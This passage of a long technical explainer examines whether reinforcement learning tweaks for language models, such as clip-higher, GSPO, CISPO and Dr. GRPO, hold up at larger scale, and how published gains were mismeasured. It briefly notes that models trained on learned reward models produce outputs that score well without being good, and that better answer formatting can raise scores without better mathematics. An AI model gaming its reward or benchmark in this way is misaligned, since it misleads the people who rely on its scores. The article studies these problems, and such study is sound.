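# Do small-scale gains from reinforcement learning tweaks for language models hold up at scale?

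## Reinforcement learning for language models and the tweaks in dispute

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scorer grades it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models apply it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They produced "reasoning" models, which write out pages of working before they answer a question in mathematics or programming, largely through reinforcement learning.

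This late stage now uses a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Meta, puts the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). That was 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two successive reasoning models.

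With spending that high, even small improvements to the algorithm are valuable, and researchers have proposed many. In their review *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention hundreds of publications in 2025 alone and cite papers that recommend opposite solutions to the same problem. Many of the proposals are tweaks, meaning single changes to the algorithm or its settings that leave the model, data and reward the same. A recipe is the complete set of choices behind a training run. A new tweak is usually presented with a chart showing that it outperforms the algorithm it modifies. Judging whether it would still do so in a run hundreds of times larger requires some knowledge of what the tweaks do.

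### Training on verifiable rewards

The scorer in this kind of training is usually a short program that extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with the known solution or, for code, runs a set of tests. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward. An older practice used a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how good an answer is, but models trained that way tend to produce outputs that score well without being good. To avoid this, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scored mathematics by the final answer alone, giving +1 for a match and −1 for anything else. It also rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without parsing algebra. For example, where the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked for the answer to be written as k − m√n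 and for the sum k + m + n, which is 19.

In each training step, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. The rollouts differ because the model samples tokens at random. The checker scores them, and training then raises the probability of every token in rollouts that scored above their prompt's average and lowers it for every token in those that scored below. The updated model writes new rollouts for the next step. Each score applies to a whole rollout rather than to individual lines of working, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

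Most of the disputed tweaks modify one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its parent, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a value model, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. GRPO discards the value model and compares each rollout with its siblings. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

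Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight rollouts in a group reach the right answer, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Scoring with +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the formula removes any shift or stretch of the rewards. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than related methods, because the advantages depend on comparison within the group. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples per prompt.

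The advantages then enter the objective, the quantity that training pushes upward:

J = average over prompts of { (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( wᵢₜ Âᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) } − β · KL

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and wᵢₜ is the importance ratio, which is the probability of token t under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The two probabilities differ because systems collect a large batch of rollouts and split it into several updates. After the first update, the remaining rollouts are slightly stale, or off-policy. Yu and colleagues made 16 updates per batch.

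Clipping keeps stale data from pushing the model too far. With ε = 0.2, training raises the probability of a token in a correct rollout until the ratio reaches 1.2, where the expression goes flat and the token has no further effect. A token in a wrong rollout stops having an effect once its ratio falls below 0.8. The last term, KL, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Many later recipes drop it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because the penalty kept the model in the region where a learned reward model was accurate, and a program that checks answers is not limited to such a region.

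### The tweaks and the faults they target

The first tweak, clip-higher, raises the upper clipping limit. Yu and colleagues proposed it after they trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, with plain GRPO and its entropy collapsed. The model's probabilities became concentrated on a few continuations, and for some prompts the rollouts were nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. With ε = 0.2, a token whose old probability was 0.9 has no effective upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, while a token at 0.01 is limited to 0.012. Clip-higher keeps ε at 0.2 for the lower limit and raises it to 0.28 for the upper limit, so the rare token can reach 0.0128. The limit resets with each round of rollouts, so these small increases can compound.

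MiniMax (2025), in *MiniMax-M1*, the Chinese developer's technical report on the model of that name, blamed clipping too and went further. Its engineers traced poor results with GRPO to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which tend to mark the points where a chain of reasoning changes direction. The base model gave these tokens low probabilities, so their ratios jumped after the first update, and clipping shut them out of the other updates on that batch. Raising the upper limit helped too little in a setup with 16 rounds of updates. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), truncates the importance weight and keeps the token. Each token contributes

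min(wᵢₜ, cap) · Âᵢ · log(probability of the token)

and the gradient treats the first factor as a fixed number. Under a cap of 5, a token in a correct rollout with a ratio of 7 still pushes the model, with weight 5; GRPO would ignore it. The truncation biases the gradient slightly, as MiniMax concedes, in return for lower variance and a contribution from every token.

Alibaba's Qwen team located the fault in the token-level ratio itself. An importance weight corrects for stale data only on average, over many samples from the same distribution, and GRPO has exactly one sample at each token position. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the weights therefore add noise, that the noise accumulates over long answers, and that it can end in a collapse from which the model does not recover. Since the reward belongs to the whole answer, their algorithm,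 GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole answer:

sᵢ = (probability of answer i under the new model / probability under the old model)^(1/|oᵢ|)

If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the raw ratio is about 21,000, but the length-normalizing exponent reduces it to 1.01. That is still far outside GSPO's clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, so clipping removes the entire answer. Zheng and colleagues aimed GSPO mainly at mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks. In a 48-layer model of this kind, a single update changed about 10% of the experts active for a given rollout, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. The team previously had to work around this by replaying the old routing.

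These diagnoses are hard to reconcile. MiniMax attributes the damage to discarded tokens, but GSPO discards roughly a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO does, and the Qwen team reports that it still learns faster. Both may be right about their own models. But MiniMax ran its comparison on Qwen2.5-32B and the Qwen team on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, and neither paper tests the other's method, so together they give readers no basis for choosing.

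Other tweaks change how the loss is averaged. GRPO uses sample-level averaging, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length before averaging over rollouts, so every rollout counts equally. If a prompt has one rollout of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each token in the short rollout weighs ten times as much as a token in the long one. Yu and colleagues objected that this gives good long reasoning too little credit and rambling, repetitive answers too little blame. Their formula weighs all 1,100 tokens in the prompt's rollouts equally. They call this a token-level loss. Khatri and colleagues call it prompt-level averaging, because each prompt still counts equally, and reserve "token-level" for pooling every token in the batch. Under batch-wide pooling, a prompt whose rollouts total 11,000 tokens would weigh ten times as much as this one.

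Liu and colleagues, in the paper on R1-Zero-like training, pointed out that dividing by length favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, because a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token. Some of the growth in answer length that other researchers had interpreted as deeper reasoning could therefore be an artefact of the formula. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. Researchers still disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small under GRPO, because right and wrong rollouts roughly balance in each step, but serious under GSPO. The model also matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that sample-level averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to one prompt vary widely in length,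 but stable on a distilled DeepSeek model of similar size, whose answers vary less.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts solves a hard prompt and four of eight solve an easier one, the absolute advantages without this division add up to 1.75 and 4, so the harder prompt gets 44% as much weight as the easier one. Dividing by the standard deviations (0.33 and 0.5) raises that to 66%. Very easy prompts gain weight in the same way. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, though one could also defend giving hard problems extra weight.

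*REINFORCE++* (2025) proposes batch-level normalization, which uses the spread of rewards across the whole training batch, partly to keep the model from overfitting to particular prompts. The version that Khatri and colleagues use still subtracts each prompt's own mean, but divides by the standard deviation of the batch. With around a thousand rollouts in a batch, that standard deviation changes little between steps, so every prompt is rescaled by nearly the same factor and the method behaves much like one with no division.

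A prompt adds nothing to the update if its eight rollouts are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The share of prompts that the model always solves grows during training, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the gradient gets noisier. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts with zero advantages and keeps generating until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues instead use zero-variance filtering, which leaves those prompts out of the average without refilling the batch. They also test a related rule, no-positive-resampling, which permanently removes any prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

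Length control deals with answers that run into the generation limit. By default, the system scores a cut-off answer as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO's overlong filtering leaves these answers out of the loss. Its soft overlong punishment applies a penalty that starts above 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Khatri and colleagues mainly rely on forced interruption, where the system inserts a sentence to tell the model that time is up and the model has to give its final answer.

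Another fix addresses a mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software used for training. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts every importance ratio. MiniMax found that this mismatch stopped its reward from growing, and its engineers traced the problem to the output layer. When they computed that layer in 32-bit precision, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from about 0.9 to about 0.99.

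### How papers present a gain

DAPO gives the best-known example of such gains, adding one change at a time and reporting the score after each. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. They date from March 2025, and newer models score far higher.

| Training setup (Qwen2.5-32B base model) | AIME 2024 score | Added points |
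|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model had scored 47, and Yu and colleagues beat that score with half as many training steps.

Each gain in the table depends on the changes added before it. The eight points for dynamic sampling are its effect on a run that already had the other four changes, and a different order could have split the 20 points quite differently. The table also gives only one number per step, with no range across seeds, the random settings that make otherwise identical runs diverge. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the one-point gain from the token-level loss is less than a third of a problem. Yu and colleagues kept that change mainly because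 it made training more stable. They warn that the effects of minor changes in data or settings can grow over a run, and that results often differ from well-founded expectations.

Other papers report different kinds of gain. MiniMax reports that CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in 50% of the steps. Steps are only a rough measure of compute, however, because dynamic sampling generates some rollouts and then discards them. Yu and colleagues say this barely affected training time, but in their system all the chips wait for the longest answer, so extra short answers add almost no time. They would add more in a system that keeps its chips busy. For Dr. GRPO the main reported gain is token efficiency, meaning similar accuracy with shorter wrong answers, and for GSPO it is stability as much as score. Reaching a higher score in a fixed run is a different gain from keeping a run stable for longer, and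 there is no reason to expect both to hold up equally well in larger runs.

### What "scale" can mean

Scale most commonly means training compute. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter showcase model, which used Dr. GRPO, for 27 hours on eight chips, or 216 GPU-hours. MiniMax ran the reinforcement learning for M1 for three weeks on 512 chips, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. That is about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours, though the chips were of different types. More compute does not always mean more data. In the Meta study, the extra compute was used for further passes over the same collection of mathematics problems.

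Scale also includes model size, and architecture changes with size. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest models are mostly mixtures of experts, in which routing causes faults that a small dense model cannot have.

Batch sizes are hard to compare because a batch can mean the rollouts collected per round or the rollouts used per update. Khatri and colleagues typically used 768 rollouts per update, as 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Yu and colleagues collected 8,192 rollouts per round and split them into updates of 512, so DAPO's batch is more than ten times larger by the first count and smaller by the second. The limit on answer length has grown from 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* to 20,480 in *DAPO* and about 32,000 in the longest runs of the Meta study. Several tweaks address faults that get worse with length, so a test on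 short answers can easily miss those faults.

The last axis of scale is the breadth of tasks. DAPO trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. M1's training mixed mathematics with logic puzzles, competitive programming, repairs to real software and open-ended writing, and a reward model scored part of it. A tweak can succeed along one of these axes and fail along another, so a claim that it scales is incomplete without the axis.

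### A curve for progress, and four fates of a gain

Training compute is the axis with a formula. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter post on the Meta study, describes the usual shape of a run as a quick rise followed by slow saturation. Khatri and colleagues model it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct, measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, so a smaller C_mid means a faster run. B sets the steepness of the curve.

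For example, if C_mid is 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 2, a run has made half its gain after 2,500 hours, 80% after 5,000 and 94% after 10,000. If B is 1, it has made only 67% after 5,000 hours and 80% after 10,000. A larger B makes a run more efficient only past the midpoint. After 1,250 hours, the run with B at 2 has made 20% of its gain, compared with 33% for the run with B at 1.

The curve shows what may happen to a tweak's advantage as compute grows. The advantage persists if the tweak raises the ceiling. If the ceiling stays the same but the run reaches it sooner, the tweak only speeds early progress. The advantage reverses if the tweaked run starts faster but has a lower ceiling, so that the plain run overtakes it. It vanishes if the tweak neither raises the score nor saves compute in the larger run, either because the original gap was due to chance or because the problem the tweak fixes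 doesn't arise in that run.

The table below gives a worked example for an invented baseline with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 2 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours.

| Fate | What the tweak does to the curve | Lead at 2,000 GPU-hours | Lead at 40,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Raises A to 0.65 | +1.0 points | +5.0 points |
| Only speeds early progress | Halves C_mid | +9.0 points | +0.2 points |
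| Reverses | Halves C_mid, lowers A to 0.55 | +6.5 points | −4.8 points |
| Vanishes | Nothing; the small-run gap was chance | Any | 0 |

In this example, the tweak with the most lasting value looks the least impressive early on, and a researcher who compared the tweaks at 2,000 hours would rank it below one that eventually does harm. A tweak that only speeds up early progress is still useful. Its lead in points nearly disappears by 40,000 hours, but it still reaches any given pass rate with half the compute. Long runs with and without the tweak will end with similar scores whether it still saves compute or its gain has vanished, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing the compute each run needs to reach the same score.

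The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. A bigger model, longer answers or a new mix of tasks requires fitting a new curve, and a tweak's effect on the old curve may not carry over. A gain can also appear only at scale. The probability mismatch that stalled MiniMax's training did not show up in smaller dense models, so a test of the 32-bit output layer on one of those models could easily have found no benefit.

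## Audits of how published gains were measured

Some gains don't appear in larger runs because they weren't real in the smaller ones. Several groups have checked for this by remeasuring published models and baselines at their original scale. A little arithmetic about noise makes their results easier to judge.

### How much noise a score contains

Suppose a model answers each of AIME's 30 problems once and has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 13 points, so even a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

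Sampling 32 answers per problem, as in *DAPO*, reduces the standard error to 1.6 points for one score and 2.3 for the gap between two scores. These are upper limits, because problems that the model always or never solves add no noise when the test is repeated. Still, resampling the answers could produce differences as large as the one point that *DAPO* credits to the token-level loss and the two points it credits to clip-higher.

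Sampling more answers to each problem doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which problems are on the exam. A model that always solves 15 of an exam's 30 problems and never solves the rest will score 50% on every repeat, but it could easily score 40% or 60% on another year's exam.

They don't remove the variation between training runs either. Sampling more answers gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it provides no information about the model that the same method would have produced from another seed. If runs differ by 3 points and a single pass through the test adds 5 points of noise, the standard error for the method is

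√( (3² + 5²/k) / R )

where k is the number of answers per problem and R is the number of training runs. One run with one answer per problem gives 5.8 points. Raising k to 32 brings that down to 3.1, and no number of answers will bring it below 3. Four runs with eight answers each use the same 32 answers per problem and give 1.7. Repeated training is expensive, which is why few comparisons of algorithms use many seeds, and the same variation puts an error margin on any fitted ceiling.

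Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, applied this kind of arithmetic to their own results. Their tweak varies the number of rollouts per prompt and stops sampling once the answers agree closely enough. They compared it with GRPO at a fixed group size that used about the same number of rollouts. Their method scored 57.2% against 53.1% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and 52.5% against 47.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The test sets had only 200 to 400 problems, which gives each score a standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points. They concluded that accuracy was at least matched and that the gain was not significant, though many papers would present gaps of 4.1 and 4.6 points as improvements. They do claim that their method needs fewer rollouts. On GSM8K it ended up using 10.4 per prompt, against 32 for standard GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

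Their caution is justified, because the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points. Reducing that error to 2 points, enough to distinguish a four-point gap from noise, takes about 1,200 problems with one answer each. A one-point gap would take nearly 20,000. Neither problem count accounts for variation between training runs.

### Testing published models again

The largest of these audits, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), first tested nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, varying one evaluation setting at a time. Across 20 runs that differed only in the seed used to sample answers, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023, another small competition set. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points.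 One model's AIME score differed by 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

Published evaluations differed in most of these settings. Among the models Hochlehnert and colleagues catalogued, the number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64 and the length limit from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When a paper copies its baseline score from another paper, the reported gain may therefore reflect the difference between the two test setups.

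They then tested published models in one standard setup. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and ran ten seeds on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The table gives some of the average scores, in percent. R1-Distill is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its large reasoning model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
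| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting point) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the three versions. Of the models that started from R1-Distill, they judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning worked much better on base models, which have not been fine-tuned. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from a base model, beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model on five of the six benchmarks.

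The paper's opening chart somewhat overstates the case against the published gains. In it, the 1.5-billion-parameter models' improvements all fall within the spread of R1-Distill's individual repeats. But an average of ten repeats varies only about a third as much as a single repeat, so a real gain can fall inside that spread. Measured against the variation in the averages, DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 3.2 standard errors, STILL-3's six-point lead is 2.6, and Open-RS2's lead is less than one. The negative verdict on STILL-3 is still reasonable, because its lead nearly disappears on the other benchmarks, and an audit with dozens of comparisons could easily produce one such result by chance.

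The audit has two limits as evidence about tweaks. Its seeds are evaluation seeds, and each published model comes from a single training run, so it supports the claim that DeepScaleR is better than its starting point, but not that the same recipe would reliably produce another model as good. It also compares models before and after reinforcement learning, whereas the gain from a tweak is the difference between two reinforcement learning runs. Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, gained 15 points on MATH-500, but the audit includes no matching model trained with plain GRPO, so it can't show how many of those points came from the tweak.

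### Baselines that start too low

A gain also looks larger if the starting score is too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely shared papers reported for models before RL training. They compared these baselines with scores from Alibaba's releases or from the audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-supervised. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline.

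*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An earlier version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers.

Their starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. The higher baseline reduces the gain from random rewards to about 6 points and from correct rewards to about 14. Better prompting and answer extraction would have added the other 15 points without any training.

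That subtraction is not quite fair, because it compares a baseline from one test setup with a trained model's score from another, and a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because they knew of no released weights for the trained models. Their comparison therefore leaves the size of the gains unknown rather than showing that they are zero.

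In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that trained models with random rewards. They also tested the models without the chat template, the standard markers that wrap a question as a dialogue, before this training. The Qwen base models did much better without the template. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly to the level it had already reached without the template. This means that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to a format.

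The software that checks answers also adds uncertainty. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a test in which four configurations of common answer-checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The way a program extracts the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. A tweak that makes a model format its answers more neatly could therefore raise its score without improving its mathematics.

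### Test problems in the training data

A model may also have learned benchmark problems during pre-training, which researchers call contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
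| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading only that first part. The sharp drop on problems published after the model is hard to explain except by contamination. Contamination might also explain why Oat-Zero's results rose by 7 points on AIME 2024 and not at all on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret that pattern as overfitting to the older benchmark, but training may have helped the model retrieve solutions it had already stored.

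Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to test rewards without contamination, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on Qwen. But the new test also differs from MATH-500 in that it involves only calculation and gives partial credit for close answers, since a model almost never matches a long decimal exactly.

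Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for stored answers inside the network. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the answers of MATH-500 problems but became worse at predicting the text of the questions. Llama and OLMo models got worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original model and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could strengthen or weaken this retrieval by scaling particular neurons in those layers. They found the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

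Contamination matters for these tweaks because the main comparisons for DAPO, CISPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all used Qwen models, though auditors have not tested all of the exact models used. Contamination raises the scores of both runs in a comparison, so it doesn't necessarily create a gap between them, but it could if one tweak brought out memorized answers faster than the other. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization on benchmarks including AIME 2024, which *DAPO* and *MiniMax-M1* used for their main comparisons.

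### Why random rewards can raise a score

Contamination accounts for much of the effect on MATH-500, but researchers dispute whether it is the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues propose clipping as a cause. When rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out on average. Clipping upsets this balance because it blocks upward pushes when the probability is above an upper limit and downward pushes when it is below a lower limit. A token that was already very likely can never reach the upper limit, so clipping blocks only downward pushes on it, and its probability tends to rise.

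Qwen2.5-Math sometimes reasons by writing program code without running it, which is likely one such behaviour. Its frequency rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2 often gained nothing from the same rewards, and Shao and colleagues advise testing new methods on several model families.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They derive limits on the size of the clipping bias and argue that it is too weak to teach the model anything, though clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers, and stronger models produce fewer of these.

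More recent experiments suggest that this account is incomplete too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training and the other from shortly after the switch to more task-focused data. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must come from the models. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers cannot explain all of the gain. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, similarly links conflicting results in this field to how well the model already suits the task.

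Results also varied widely between runs in the same experiments. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the best of 16 runs took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A single run could therefore have given a result far from the average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues had found similar variation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO with random rewards improved the model under one seed and damaged it under another. Performance stayed about the same with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient, as theory predicts when the rewards carry no information.

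Random rewards are an extreme case, and correct rewards should make runs more consistent. Fayyazi and colleagues found spreads of only 0.2 to 0.4 points in a three-seed test on a different Qwen model. But the experiments by Oertell and colleagues suggest that clipping and normalization may shift a score even when there is nothing to learn, so a gain from changing them does not prove that the model is learning more from its rewards. Running each version with random rewards over several seeds would be a useful control.

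### What a better measurement cannot settle

A gain that fails an audit may still be real. If C-GRPO truly added four points of accuracy, a test with 200 to 400 problems would show a gap of more than two standard errors less than 20% of the time. A baseline that is 15 points too low makes the reported gain unreliable, but the method may still have helped.

Even a sound measurement on a small run does not predict the result of a large one. In the earlier worked example, the tweak that eventually does harm has the bigger early lead, so more careful measurement at that stage would only add confidence in the wrong choice. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models without training them further, so even DeepScaleR's well-supported gain has been shown only for the compute its developers used.

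## Side-by-side comparisons on small models

Papers that propose tweaks usually differ in model, data, software and length of training, so their published gains are not directly comparable. Several groups have therefore implemented many tweaks in one codebase and changed one choice at a time. Each study needs dozens or hundreds of runs, so the models rarely exceed 14 billion parameters and most runs are short.

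### Tweaks that depend on the model and the data

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues from Alibaba and several universities trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they used a base version and an aligned version, which Alibaba had already trained further to reason and follow instructions. They prepared easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each. Each batch had eight rollouts for each of 128 prompts, and answers could normally be up to about 8,000 tokens long.

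| Tweak | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Aligned models | Base models, where it could lower scores |
| Token-level loss | Base 8B model, especially on hard problems | Aligned 8B model, where sample-level averaging usually did better |
| No division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Overlong filtering | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

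Dividing by the standard deviation can destabilize training on easy problems because the model soon gets nearly everything right and the rewards barely vary. If 99% of the rollouts in a batch are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the standard deviation of the batch is about 0.1. Dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about ten, which can make the updates too large. On hard problems the rewards stay mixed, so the division does no harm.

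The clip-higher result conflicts with *DAPO*, which introduced the tweak on a base model and credited it with two points. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in their base models, so raising the limit would affect few tokens. One possible reason is that DAPO made 16 updates on each batch of rollouts, while Liu and colleagues' batch settings suggest a single update, which leaves less time for importance ratios to drift from 1. The best limit also varied with model size. The aligned 4B model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value they tried, while the 8B model did best at 0.28.

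They also looked at which tokens clipping affected. With the limit at 0.2, these were often connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", while at 0.28 they were mostly common function words. This fits MiniMax's complaint that clipping suppresses the words that redirect a chain of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also report that batch-level normalization works more reliably when the rewards have a larger scale. But both the group-level and batch-level formulas cancel any rescaling of the rewards, as in the earlier GRPO example, so the effect must come from something outside the formula or from chance. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because the published configuration lists a single seed and the results are smoothed curves with no spread across repeated runs. The advice on aligned models has the same weakness, and ordinary training improved those models by only about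 2%, which leaves little room for one tweak to stand out from another.

### Simple recipes against elaborate ones

Liu and colleagues combined the two changes that had worked best on base models into a recipe called Lite PPO. It uses the ordinary PPO loss without a value model, plus a token-level loss and a form of batch-level normalization that still subtracts each prompt's own mean. Lite PPO beat GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on both base models. On the smaller one, the other two peaked and then collapsed while Lite PPO kept improving.

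The table above makes this result less surprising. DAPO includes clip-higher, which did not help base models, and length controls whose value depends on the maximum answer length. The comparison also favoured Lite PPO, because its two components had already come out ahead on the same models and benchmarks, while DAPO's settings came from a much larger model with longer answers. The study did not isolate dynamic sampling, to which *DAPO* attributes its largest single gain.

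*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple recipe in much longer runs. It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that already reasoned well, using GRPO with clip-higher and fixed settings. Each run used 32 GPUs for about 15 days (roughly 11,500 GPU-hours). The run that started from DeepSeek's R1-Distill model reached an average of 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe with scheduled length penalties, had reached 53.1% from the same starting model. The run that started from OpenMath-Nemotron used the same settings and reached 64.3%, against 63.8% for QuestA, which adds partial solutions to the questions as hints.

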